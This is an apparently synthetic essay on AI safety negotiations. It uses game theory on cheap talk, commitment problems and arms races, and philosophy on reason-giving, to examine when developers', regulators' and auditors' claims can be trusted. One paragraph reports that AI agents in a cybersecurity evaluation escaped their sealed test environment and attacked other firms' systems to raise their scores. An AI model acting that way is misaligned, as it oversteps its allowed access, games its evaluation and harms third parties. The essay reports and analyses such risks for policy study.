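# Verifiable commitments and sincere disclosure in AI safety negotiations

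## What is being negotiated, and what can each party misrepresent?

A safety commitment in artificial intelligence (AI) is a promise by an AI company to limit, test or disclose some part of its work because that work could do serious harm. Companies make these promises to governments, the public and one another, and the parties seldom have the same information. A company knows more about its own models than outsiders do, and it could gain or lose money and reputation depending on what outsiders believe about them. The agencies that write the rules and the auditors who check compliance are in a similar position.

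Parties bargaining under these conditions can look for two kinds of assurance. One is reliability that others can check, meaning the degree to which a party's reports match the facts and its conduct matches its promises. The other is sincerity, meaning that a party says what it believes and gives its real reasons for acting. Either might discourage misrepresentation, which is causing others to believe something false in order to gain an advantage, whether by a false statement, an exaggeration or an omission. Economists and scholars of war began studying how well each one works long before today's AI companies existed.

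### The parties and the commitments

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the most capable AI systems, called frontier models. Regulators are public bodies that can write rules for developers and punish violations. Auditors, such as the nonprofit evaluator METR, examine a developer's models and practices from outside. In 2026 these three groups negotiated mostly over training limits, tests before release, incident reports and outside access.

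Limits on training are the most ambitious item. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that every company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that each developer adopt common limits and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor its AI had reached a particular milestone. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve, and noted that labs rarely share such data. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam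 Altman and Greg Brockman, goes further and proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have developers test their models before release, publish a summary of the results and engage an independent evaluator to review them in public. Anthropic says California and New York law already requires the tests and the summary. Altman wants some of this work to happen earlier. *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that OpenAI has begun to write a safety case (a structured argument that the risks are under control) before starting any training run it expects to raise capability sharply. The article also relays a report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have held talks on a joint standards body.

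According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's proposed framework would require serious security incidents to be reported to a government agency within 15 days. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common protocols for reporting incidents.

Outside access matters to all the other commitments because it is how anyone would find out whether a developer had kept them. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to slow down, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed the company to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. The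 voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House that month also includes independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation.

### What each party knows, and which way it leans

A developer knows how capable its unreleased models are, what went wrong in its tests, and how much its own AI is speeding up its research. Outsiders see the released product and whatever the company chooses to publish.

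Developers have an incentive to understate risk. Bad news can delay a release, bring on regulation or frighten investors, and in September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing very large public stock offerings, though OpenAI had postponed its own until after the end of the year. But developers also have legitimate reasons to keep quiet. When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures, he conceded that doing so "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes this passage and thanks OpenAI for publishing them anyway. It is therefore hard for outsiders to tell whether a silent company is hiding a frightening result or protecting a trade secret.

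A developer may also be tempted to overstate risk, either so that a new rule or shared limit holds back a rival or because a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings get it "accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture" (bending public rules to serve the companies they govern). The accusation may be quite unfair, but it is plausible enough to make some listeners discount the warnings, including any true ones. Whether a developer overstates or understates risk probably depends on its position in the race. A leader gains from rules that preserve the current ranking, while a company in third place would prefer a limit that the leader reaches first.

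Developers also have a reason to embellish their safety practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers, which leads competitors to copy them. New hires at Anthropic are asked to tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over. If this works as Amodei says, it encourages good conduct. But it also rewards companies that only appear to have the practices, and job candidates are poorly placed to tell the difference.

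A regulator also has private information about how many engineers it employs, how well they understand what a developer sends them, whether its lawyers think a fine would survive in court, and whether the current government would back it in a dispute. It has an incentive to overstate its capacity to enforce, because apparent capacity can deter violations even when the real capacity is missing. An agency that receives incident reports within 15 days, for example, has little to gain from disclosing that none of its staff can check them. When the same agency seeks funding, it may have reason to understate its capacity.

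An auditor knows what it saw, how long it looked and what it had to leave out, while readers of its report mostly see a conclusion. An auditor that wants influence, or wants the developer to invite it back, has reason to make the work sound more thorough than it was. In its framework, Anthropic raises a commercial version of this problem, "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the most lenient auditor. The Decoder reports that the framework would counter this with a system for rating and assigning evaluators.

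The notice that opens METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example of the opposite of overstatement. Anthropic had a redaction right, the contractual power to remove material from the published report, and METR told readers that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR's terms allowed it to disclose all this. Under a stricter contract, or with a less scrupulous auditor, the same high-level conclusions could have been published without the notice, and readers would not have known that evidence had been removed.

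### Sincerity is one thing, reliability another

It is tempting to suppose that an honest party is a safe one to deal with. Two cases pull these apart.

The first case is a developer that is sincere but wrong about its own model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts that on July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken out of their sealed test environment, got onto the internet and attacked other firms' systems, including those of Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their scores. If OpenAI had assured a negotiating partner a month earlier that the environment was secure, it could have done so in good faith, and the partner would have relied on something false. This would not count as misrepresentation, since nobody would have been seeking an advantage from the error, but the partner would be no better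 off. Sincere disclosure can also fall short in less dramatic cases. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open to several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were quite uncertain what to make of it. On a question like that, even a completely candid developer can only report that it is uncertain.

Suppose an insincere developer complies only because it is being watched. Its executives think the training limit is silly, signed the agreement for good press, and would exceed the limit tomorrow if they could do it unseen. They stay under it because evaluators with company laptops are embedded in the company, and they report accurately because a false report would be exposed within a week. This developer is reliable by the definition above, even though its stated reasons are false.

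Most negotiating partners would rather deal with the second developer, at least over a limit that evaluators can measure. But that developer behaves well only where it is watched. If the forbidden work moves to a building the evaluators can't enter, or the technology changes so that the limit no longer covers what matters, its conduct starts to depend on what its executives really think of the agreement. This is the best reason to care about sincerity, because no contract foresees everything, and a party's actual reasons are some guide to what it will do in situations the contract doesn't cover.

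### Hidden facts and future conduct

A further distinction, about what the parties are unsure of, comes from the study of war. War is costly to both sides, so before it starts there ought to be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders fail to find one. He argued that most of the usual answers do not address this question, and that two mechanisms explain most of these failures.

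One reason states go to war instead of settling is that they have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. Leaders know things about their own armies and resolve that the enemy does not. In principle they could tell each other and settle accordingly, but a state that seems stronger or more determined than it is may win concessions, and a state that hides its strength may fight better if war comes. In Fearon's model, one state can announce, without penalty, what it would fight for, and the other then decides how much to take. The announcement doesn't affect that decision, because if it did, every state, weak or strong, would make whichever announcement led the other to take the least, and the other would learn nothing.

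His example is July 1914. On July 21 the Russian foreign minister sincerely warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning made little impression in Berlin, where the secretary of state had written three days earlier that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Russia would have said the same thing if it had been bluffing, so its incentive to lie weakened even an honest warning. An AI company with a true and alarming result to report is in a similar position.

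Fearon's other mechanism is the commitment problem, in which two sides cannot reach a bargain they both prefer because at least one of them would have an incentive to renege on it later. This can happen even when both sides know every relevant fact, including that one of them will want to break the deal. Among states, the problem arises because no higher authority enforces their agreements. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both mechanisms to states racing to build superintelligence and finds the commitment problem more dangerous.

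A training limit raises both difficulties. The current loss of a developer's best model is a hidden fact, but somebody in the company knows it and the right document would prove it. No document can show whether the developer will stop at the limit next spring, because the developer has not yet made that decision. A developer could open all its files, answer every question truthfully, and still have good reason to break the agreement in six months. The choice of metric can make this worse. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems. A developer could therefore respect a limit on loss and still make its models more capable by other means.

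### Two developers and a training limit

A small example, in the form of a game, makes the commitment problem precise. In economics, a game specifies the parties, the choices available to each, what each knows when choosing, and the payoff each receives from every combination of choices.

Developers A and B agree on a training limit. Each then decides whether to keep to it, without seeing what the other does. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

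| | B keeps the limit | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| A breaks it | 10, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both parties keep the limit, each gets 6, because they go slower, at less risk, and neither falls behind. If one secretly breaks it, the violator pulls ahead and gets 10, while the other gets 0. If both break it, they are back in the race and get 3 each.

If B keeps the limit, A gets 6 by keeping it and 10 by breaking it, so the temptation to cheat is 10 − 6 = 4. If B breaks the limit, A gets 0 by keeping it and 3 by breaking it. A therefore does better by breaking the limit whatever B does, and the same is true for B. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. The only equilibrium in this game is for both parties to break the limit, which gives them 3 each when they could have had 6 each. This is a prisoner's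 dilemma, the term Axios also used for the industry's predicament over slowing down.

If both chief executives first promise, publicly and with feeling, to keep the limit, the payoffs in the table do not change, and the temptation to cheat is still 4. A's promise also does not help B work out what A intends. Suppose that it would persuade B to keep the limit. Persuading B is worth 6 to A if A means to keep the limit too (6 instead of 0), and 7 if A means to cheat (10 instead of 3), so A has, if anything, slightly more reason to promise when it means to cheat.

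Real developers may not all have these payoffs. A's researchers might resign if the company broke its word, or its founders might feel unbearable guilt. If that loss is worth more than 4 to A, then A keeps the limit even when nobody is watching. Or A might fear an uncontrolled race so much that secretly winning it is worth only 5, in which case A would rather keep the limit as long as B does. A party's type consists of hidden characteristics like these, such as how far it would break an agreement if it could do so unseen. B cannot observe A's type, and every type of A has reason to claim to be trustworthy. So the hidden fact B would most like to know is how A will act in the future.

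The example is crude because it leaves out the public, who would bear much of the harm from a reckless race, and assumes the developers meet only once. Fearon notes that reputation can have some force when parties deal with each other enough times. The example still shows that a remedy must change the payoffs or give B true information about A.

Five things might help. Talk could help if the developers' interests overlap enough for a free, unverified statement to be informative. Giving reasons could help if a developer that sincerely explains why it wants the limit either binds itself by doing so or reveals its type. A developer could offer evidence, in the form of records that it was free to withhold but could not have faked. It could also take a step that an untrustworthy company would lose too much by copying. Inspection directly reduces the temptation to violate the limit, because a violator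 who might be caught can no longer count on the payoff of 10.

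## When can an unverified statement be believed?

Cheap talk is a message that is free to send, that nobody can check and that binds nobody. When a developer assures a regulator that its unreleased model is safe, the assurance is usually cheap talk, because a careless company could say the same thing just as easily. Such assurances are sometimes worthless, but economists have found conditions under which a listener can learn something from them, even when the speaker has a motive to mislead.

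### One developer, one regulator

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender knows something that a receiver does not. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects both. The sender cannot commit to a policy of disclosure, and the receiver cannot commit to a way of responding (Wolitzky, 2024, *Lecture 4*).

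Suppose a developer knows the risk t that its new model poses, where t is a number from 0 to 1. The regulator knows only that every value is equally likely, and it chooses a restriction a, on the same scale, that it wants to equal t. The developer also wants a tighter restriction on a more dangerous model, since an accident would hurt the company too, but its ideal restriction is always lower than the regulator's by a fixed amount b. Each party's loss is the squared distance between the restriction and its ideal, so the regulator loses (a − t)² and the developer loses (a − (t − b))². Let b be 0.1.

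If the regulator believed any number it heard, a developer with a risk of 0.6 would report 0.5 and get the restriction it wanted. The regulator would anticipate this and add 0.1 to every report, so the developer would report 0.4 instead, and so on. Exact reports therefore cannot be credible, however small the gap b between the restrictions the two sides prefer, because the developer can always gain by understating its risk slightly.

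A vaguer report can survive. Suppose the developer says "low" when the risk is below some cutoff c and "high" when it is above. A regulator that hears "low" knows only that t lies between 0 and c, so its best choice is the midpoint, c/2. If it hears "high", its best choice is (1 + c)/2. The messages hold up only if a developer whose risk is exactly c does not care which one it sends, which means that its ideal restriction, c − b, must lie halfway between the two:

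c − b = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], so c = ½ + 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.7, and the regulator sets a restriction of either 0.35 or 0.85. A developer with a risk of 0.8 would like a restriction of 0.7. If it truthfully says "high", it gets 0.85, which is too strict by 0.15. If it says "low", it gets 0.35, which is too lax by 0.35. The developer therefore tells the truth, because the only lie available would lower the restriction too far.

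The developer cannot credibly say more than this. In this example, each interval of risk must be shorter than the one below it by 4b. Three intervals at b = 0.1 would have lengths L, L − 0.4 and L − 0.8, which can add up to 1 only if the last is negative. A developer with b = 0.05 could use three messages, with cutoffs at about 0.53 and 0.87, and one with b = 0.01 could use seven. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of their model, the sender reveals only the interval that contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it, so the theorem still holds.

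As b grows, the cutoff rises, reaching 1 at b = 0.25, a quarter of the scale. A developer with the greatest possible risk then wants a restriction of 0.75, halfway between the 0.5 it would get by saying "low" and the 1 it would get by admitting its risk, so it is indifferent between the two. Every other developer strictly prefers to say "low". The statement therefore carries no information about risk, and the regulator sets 0.5 whatever the developer says.

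When b = 0.1, bad news is more precise than good news. A report of "high" narrows the risk to a range 0.3 wide, while "low" leaves a range 0.7 wide. A regulator should therefore pay close attention when a company that dislikes restrictions says its own model is dangerous, and should treat reassurance as weak evidence.

The developer also suffers from its own lack of credibility. Without any communication, the regulator's average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. With the two messages, it falls to about 0.031. The developer's average loss is always the regulator's plus b², so with the two messages it is about 0.041. If the developer were unable to lie, its average loss would be only 0.01. A developer thinking ahead should therefore want somebody to make its reports checkable, even though, once it has a particular risk to report, it would rather misreport it slightly.

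### How much this depends on shared interests

Everything above assumes that the developer wants more restriction when the risk is greater. Sobel (2007), in lecture notes titled *Cheap Talk*, states the general requirement that senders who know different things must want different actions from the receiver. If a company wants the lightest possible rules whatever its tests show, it will always send whichever message produces them, and the regulator will learn nothing. This is what happened in Fearon's model of states announcing what they would fight for. An AI company probably does care to some extent about how dangerous its product is, since it faces lawsuits and its own staff work with it. Whether b is nearer 0.05 or 0.5 depends on how much the company cares relative to a regulator, which nobody knows.

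Even when b is small, there is always another equilibrium, called babbling, in which the regulator ignores everything the developer says, so the developer has no reason to say anything meaningful. One argument against this equilibrium is that a developer with t = 1 would rather confess. Babbling gives it a restriction of 0.5 when it wants 0.9, while confessing would give it 1, and few safer companies would want the regulator to mistake them for it. Wolitzky describes work by Chen, Kartik and Sobel showing that, if this most dangerous developer must have nothing to gain from confessing, only the most informative equilibrium survives in an example like this one. In the two-message equilibrium, the developer already gets 0.85, which it prefers to 1. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds a slight aversion to lying, which can also favor the more informative equilibrium.

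The reverse holds for a developer that gains from overstating risk, whose reassurances are credible but whose warnings carry little weight. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two competing labs, each with a private warning system, that decide whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show each other their warning evidence. Because the labs are competing, a warning from one looks like a tactic to the other. They also fear losing their place in the race, so they set too high a threshold of risk for acting, and even compelling warnings fail to make them cooperate.

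A speaker with no selfish motive can also fail to be believed. *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo, 2022) considers an expert who cares only about the welfare of society and advises many parties that all contribute to a common harm. Under mild assumptions, the expert can convey no information when there are many contributors or the damage is not very severe, and the contributors act on their prior beliefs. This is probably because each contributor bears only part of the harm it causes, so the expert wants all of them to cut back further than any of them wants to. The expert therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and the contributors know it. A panel of sincere scientists advising a dozen AI companies could be in this position.

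### Asking about more things, or asking more people

A regulator that cannot learn how dangerous a developer's models are may still learn which of them is worse. Wolitzky gives an example, from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller wants a sale but does not care which good it sells, so the buyer learns nothing from praise for both but can believe the seller about which is better. If the buyer's values for each good and for buying nothing are all equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, this comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides benefit.

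By the same logic, a developer might credibly tell a regulator who has time for only one inspection which of two models needs it more. But the developer must be indifferent between the two answers. If it has even a slight private preference, say because one model is due for release next month, it may answer according to that preference rather than the facts. Wolitzky raises this doubt about the whole class of results.

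Consulting several speakers can reveal more. Suppose two developers both know t, and each wants the restriction 0.1 lower than the regulator does. The regulator asks them separately and believes the higher report. If one tells the truth, the other gains nothing by understating, because the regulator will ignore the lower number. Overstating would move the restriction further from what it wants. So both can report t exactly, though each is as biased as before. Wolitzky describes a rougher version, in which the receiver responds to any disagreement with an action that both senders hate.

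Checking one developer's report against another's works only if the developers cannot listen to each other. If the second hears the first report before speaking, it will confirm a number that is slightly too low, and the first knows that it will. In a 2001 study of experts who speak in turn, Krishna and Morgan found that consulting two experts who lean the same way is never better than consulting the less biased one alone. When the two lean in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and a further round of rebuttal can bring out the whole truth. On this account, a regulator that holds open hearings would do better to invite a developer and one of its fiercest critics than two developers.

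Even the separate interviews fail if the parties collude. Two developers that agree beforehand to report t − 0.1 will give matching reports and both get the restriction they want. An auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract may match that developer's report without an explicit agreement.

Battaglini showed in 2002 that biased parties can also be believed when a decision has several dimensions. For example, a regulator might set one rule for AI in cybersecurity and another for AI in biology. A security company wants a lax cybersecurity rule but has no stake in the biology rule, and the reverse is true for a drug company. The regulator can learn the full truth by asking each company about the rule in which it has no stake, however large the companies' biases are. This fails if both companies want the same thing, because neither is then impartial about it.

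These results assume that every speaker has observed the same facts without error. Real evaluators run different tests and honestly disagree. A regulator that always believed the more alarming report would therefore be relying on the evaluator with the noisiest tests, and one that punished disagreement would punish evaluators for honestly reporting what they found.

### Promises and intentions

Unlike the statements of fact considered so far, a promise to respect a training limit is about what the speaker will do. Whether to believe it depends on what each party wants from the other.

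An unverified statement can easily be believed when two parties mainly want to coordinate. If two developers need a common format for incident reports and one announces which format it will use, the other should believe it, because the first would only hurt itself by lying. But in the two-developer training game, a promise tells the other developer nothing, because honest developers and cheats make the same one.

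An intermediate case arises if secretly winning the race is worth 5 to each developer instead of 10. Each still gets 6 if both keep the limit and 3 if both race, and a developer that keeps the limit alone gets 0. Each developer then wants to keep the limit if the other keeps it, and to break it if the other breaks it. Economists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A developer should keep the limit only if it thinks the probability p that the other will keep it is above 75 percent, since 6p exceeds 5p + 3(1 − p) only when p is greater than 3/4.

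Aumann argued in 1990 that a promise could not supply that confidence. A developer that has already decided to break the limit still prefers the other to keep it, because that gives it 5 instead of 3. It would therefore promise to keep the limit whether or not it intended to, so the promise is no evidence about what it will do. Farrell was more hopeful. In a 1996 survey with Rabin, he pointed out that a developer whose promise is believed does better by keeping it, because it gets 6 instead of 5. He suspected that talk would do a good deal to help players in this game cooperate. Aumann seems right that the promise reveals nothing about a decision already made. But two executives who talk before either has decided may be using the conversation to settle on a plan, and whether that plan holds depends on Farrell's condition that each developer does better by keeping a promise the other believes.

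Hostile statements can be more informative than friendly ones, because making them is risky. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) models crises in which a threatened state can back down or stand firm, but can also find new allies, build arms or strike first. An adversary's statements can then change what others believe about its intentions, even if the statements carry no penalty in themselves. A state that makes a threat may provoke a reaction it would rather avoid, so not every state will choose to make one.

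### How talk can stop an arms race

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models unverified talk between two states that decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, each gets 0. Building costs a state c, which only that state knows. If only one builds, it also gains a small amount μ, and the other loses d, which is larger than any possible c.

Nearly every state in this model would prefer that nobody build, and would build only out of fear. A few, whose cost c is below μ, would build no matter what. A state whose cost is just above μ builds in case its opponent is one of them. A state with a slightly higher cost then has more opponents to fear, so it builds too, and so on up the range of costs. Baliga and Sjöström show that every state builds if F(c) × d is at least c for every c, where F(c) is the probability that a state's cost is below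 c. This condition holds when every cost is equally likely, so both states then build with certainty, however rare the aggressive ones are.

Now let each state announce "Dove" or "Hawk" before deciding. Every state wants its opponent not to build, so it looks as though every state will say "Dove" and nobody will learn anything. An arrangement in which the more aggressive half owns up to being hawkish fails too, since their opponents would arm in response. Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which the states in the middle say "Hawk". It has three groups:

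| Group | Cost of building | Says | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | lowest | Dove | builds whatever it hears |
| Fairly tough | middling | Hawk | builds unless the other also said Hawk |
| Normal | highest | Dove | builds only if the other said Hawk |

The fairly tough states say "Hawk" because it removes their uncertainty. If two states both say "Hawk", each learns that the other is not among the most aggressive, and neither builds. If one says "Hawk" and the other says "Dove", the hawk knows that both will build. For a state that mainly wants to match its opponent's move, this certainty matters more than a better chance of facing an unarmed opponent. Because the fairly tough states don't say "Dove", the states that do are also safer to trust, since fewer of them are tempted to build from fear.

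The effect can be large. Consider an example in which every cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely, d is 1.5 and μ is 0.0026. Only about one state in 400 would build regardless, yet without talk both states always build. With talk, Baliga and Sjöström's equations put about 6 percent of states in the very tough group, 4 percent in the fairly tough group and 90 percent in the normal group. Neither state then builds in about 81 percent of encounters. Both build in about 8 percent, and in the remaining 11 percent a very tough state builds alone against a normal one that believed it. As μ shrinks towards zero, the chance that neither builds approaches 100 percent.

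That 11 percent is the drawback of the arrangement. Baliga and Sjöström show that any talk that prevents an otherwise certain arms race must leave some peaceful states open to exploitation, because the most aggressive state never has a reason to identify itself. They illustrate the danger with the 1935 naval accord, which limited the German fleet to 35 percent of the size of the British one and which Hitler did not intend to respect. There are also less encouraging equilibria, including one in which peace prevails only about half the time and another in which nobody listens.

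Whether talk helps with a training limit depends on which game the developers are in. Baliga and Sjöström state that talk is useful when unconditional aggressors are rare and useless in a prisoner's dilemma, where every party is one. The competitive pressure that the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* complained of exists in both games. The games differ in whether a developer would still break the limit if it were sure that its rivals were keeping it. Asking the developers will not settle this, because each has reason to say it would keep the limit.

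### Safety agreements in a larger population

Codes of ethics and international recommendations on AI are meant for many signatories, not just two. An evolutionary model of such agreements is used to study when cooperation will spread among parties that copy whoever is doing better rather than calculate their best move.

The model places parties in random groups. Each party starts with an endowment, which can be set at 1, and gives up an amount k if it cooperates. A group is safe if its share of cooperators reaches a threshold. Otherwise, there is a probability r that every member loses a fraction m of its endowment. A cooperator therefore expects 1 − k in a safe group and 1 − k − rm in an unsafe one, while a defector expects 1 or 1 − rm. Defectors always do better than cooperators in the same group because they face the same risk without giving up k.

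After play, a randomly chosen party compares its payoff with another's. It copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(λ(own payoff − other's payoff))), so it usually imitates a more successful party. The number λ sets how strongly payoffs affect this choice, and occasional random switches keep either strategy from disappearing for good. Over time the population settles into one of four patterns. In one, everyone defects, and in another, which is rare, everyone cooperates. In the other two, universal defection and a mixture of cooperators and defectors are both stable, and the patterns differ in which of these states the population occupies most of the time.

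Cooperation does better when k, the amount a party gives up by cooperating, is small and the expected loss rm is large. It also does better in small groups. A party's own choice makes a difference only when its group is exactly one cooperator short of the threshold, so cooperating is worthwhile only if the chance of this, multiplied by rm, exceeds k. Suppose half the population cooperates, the threshold is half the group and rm is 0.5. In a group of four, a party's choice has a 37.5 percent chance of being decisive, so the party gains from cooperating if k is below about 0.19. This limit falls to about 0.09 in a group of 20 and 0.04 in a group of 100. A demanding threshold also hinders cooperation, because the population may rarely reach a cooperative mixture even when that mixture is stable in principle.

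The modellers conclude from this that safety agreements should start among small, independent groups, should be voluntary so that willing cooperators can find one another, and should ask for a few things at a time. They were therefore pessimistic about the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO was then drafting for its 193 member states. They saw little reason to expect more of it than of 84 earlier documents.

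The model leaves out signals that parties could send before play without lowering their payoffs. Signing an agreement is itself the cooperative act, and it lowers the signer's payoff, while refusing does not. The modellers note that whether parties who say they will cooperate then do so is a separate question, and that signals requiring little sacrifice can be dishonest. Leaving such signals out is a large omission. UNESCO's member states adopted the recommendation in November 2021, which suggests that signing required very little of them and that the real choice came afterwards. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats the meaning of a public commitment as dependent on how a community uses it. If careful and careless companies all publish the same principles, readers can't use those principles to tell them apart.

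Other evolutionary models include talk. In *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025), players first signal an intention to cooperate or stay silent, then see each other's choice, and then cooperate or defect. These costless signals can support cooperation when players interact within a network, but only under some conditions. In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026), Song, Shen and colleagues put a similar signalling stage before a donation game, in which a cooperator gives up some of their own payoff to benefit someone else. They found that some random experimentation by players increases cooperation.

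This is compatible with the finding that talk is useless in a prisoner's dilemma, because the players are different. The players here follow rules picked up by imitation, such as cooperating only with those who signal, and in a network cooperators can cluster together and benefit from each other's cooperation. A chief executive who works out that cheating has a payoff of 10 and honesty a payoff of 6 is not bound by any such rule. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, too few for successful strategies to spread by imitation as they can in a large population.

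The advice to start small has a more serious weakness when the danger is catastrophic. In the model, a group that fails to cooperate harms only its own members, so the groups that cooperate prosper and others copy them. A disaster caused by one group of AI developers could harm everybody, including the groups that cooperated. The model also leaves out the race between developers. A defector in the model avoids the burden of cooperating but does not overtake anyone, whereas a developer that secretly breaks a training limit gains an advantage because the others are keeping to it.

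The modellers' suggestion that overstating the consequences of failure may do less harm than understating them also fits poorly with the rest of this theory. They reason that parties in the model respond to the risk they perceive. Overstatement might work once, on an audience that took warnings at face value. But Crawford and Sobel's regulator would expect the exaggeration and discount it. It would then discount the next warning too, even if that came from a developer that had found something really dangerous.

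## Do sincerely stated reasons make people or AI agents keep their word?

The speakers in these models send only a number, a promise, or a word such as "Dove" or "Hawk". Real negotiators also give reasons. A developer that asks for a training limit will usually say why it wants one, and some philosophers and political scientists think the explanation makes the developer easier to trust. Others reply that stated reasons are also cheap talk.

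### What a reason adds to a promise

One argument for giving reasons is that they open a position to criticism. If a developer says it opposes a limit based on pretraining loss because loss is a poor measure of danger, the other parties can respond with evidence about loss. If it stated only its opposition, they wouldn't know what to dispute. By giving its reason, the developer has also implied that it would accept a limit based on a better measure, and the others can test this by proposing one. If it then finds a new objection, its stated reason may not have been its real one. A reason also sets a standard for later cases, so a company that has called independent tests indispensable will find it awkward to call them a needless burden a few months later.

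The argument also assumes that the speaker is willing to give way to a better argument, or that somebody can penalize inconsistency. Otherwise, stated reasons don't restrain a speaker who doesn't mind losing an argument or being inconsistent.

Habermas's *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) distinguishes communicative action, in which people try to reach an understanding, from strategic action, in which they try to get a result out of one another. On his account, anyone who makes a serious assertion implicitly claims that it is true, that it fits norms both sides accept, and that they mean it. A listener can challenge any of these claims. The speaker can defend the first two with arguments, but Habermas held that speakers can show sincerity only by acting consistently afterwards. So even in a theory centered on sincere argument, listeners must judge sincerity by conduct, which is very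 close to judging reliability.

Risse (2000) applied the theory to diplomacy in *"Let's Argue!"*. He distinguishes bargaining, in which negotiators exchange threats and offers while their preferences stay fixed, from arguing, in which they are prepared to change their minds about the facts and even about what they want. One of his cases is the Soviet Union's acceptance in 1990 that a united Germany could belong to NATO, which he attributes partly to persuasion. This is hard to confirm, because the Soviet Union was short of money and West Germany was offering it. His other case concerns governments accused of human rights abuses. Such a government may adopt the language of rights merely to quiet its critics, and then find itself arguing about whether it complies with norms it has accepted in words. Risse calls this self-entrapment. The government need not be sincere at the start, but its critics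 must keep pressing and be able to find out what it is doing.

Elster (1995), in *Strategic Uses of Argument*, was more suspicious. He studied the assemblies that wrote constitutions in Philadelphia in 1787 and in France from 1789. Speakers there often had good strategic reasons to present their interests as principles, since an appeal to principle may persuade people who would only be annoyed by an appeal to interest. They also disguised threats about what they would do as warnings about what would happen anyway. A developer that says a strict rule will drive research abroad could be making either a threat or a warning.

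Elster still thought that giving reasons restrains people. A speaker who pretends to act on principle has to choose one that doesn't match their interests too neatly, or nobody will believe them. They also can't abandon it the following week, when it goes against their interests. He called this the civilizing force of hypocrisy. It restrains liars as well as honest people, which suggests that much of the benefit of giving reasons comes from the public record and little from sincerity. The restraint is weaker when speakers have more respectable principles to choose from. For example, a leading developer can cite safety to defend a common ceiling, while a trailing one can cite competition to ask for room to catch up.

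Candor and consistency can also conflict. The Philadelphia delegates met in secret, which let them change their minds without embarrassment, while the French deputies spoke before crowds that remembered what they had said. Developers who negotiate a training limit privately may give franker reasons, but outsiders will have no record to hold them to.

### Public reasons as assurance

Political philosophers have had a similar argument about citizens. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls imagined a society whose members follow different religions and moral doctrines but share principles of justice. These citizens face a stag hunt. Each is willing to support fair institutions if the others will too, but may fear that the others would use the state to impose their own doctrine if they could.

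Rawlsians such as Weithman, in *Why Political Liberalism?* (2010), think public reason helps solve the problem. Public reasons are those that people with different reasonable doctrines could all accept. When citizens and officials defend laws with such reasons, they assure one another that they are loyal to the shared principles and are not waiting for a chance to take over.

Kogelmann and Stich (2016) object, in *When Public Reason Fails Us*, that speaking in public reasons is too easy to reassure anybody who needs reassurance. A zealot can learn to do it, and would want to while the zealot's side is weak. Kogelmann and Stich instead recommend discourse that draws on the differing doctrines citizens actually hold. They argue that it can reassure people because the speaker sacrifices something by engaging in it, and they compare it to a blood oath.

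A Rawlsian could reply that most citizens in this society prefer justice as long as others support it, so Farrell's hopes for talk in a stag hunt apply here too. This is persuasive where zealots are rare, but it doesn't help anyone identify them. Another reply is that a politician who uses public reason gives up the supporters that sectarian appeals would attract, and that this sacrifice may be larger for a zealot. But the zealot can avoid most of it by reassuring followers in private.

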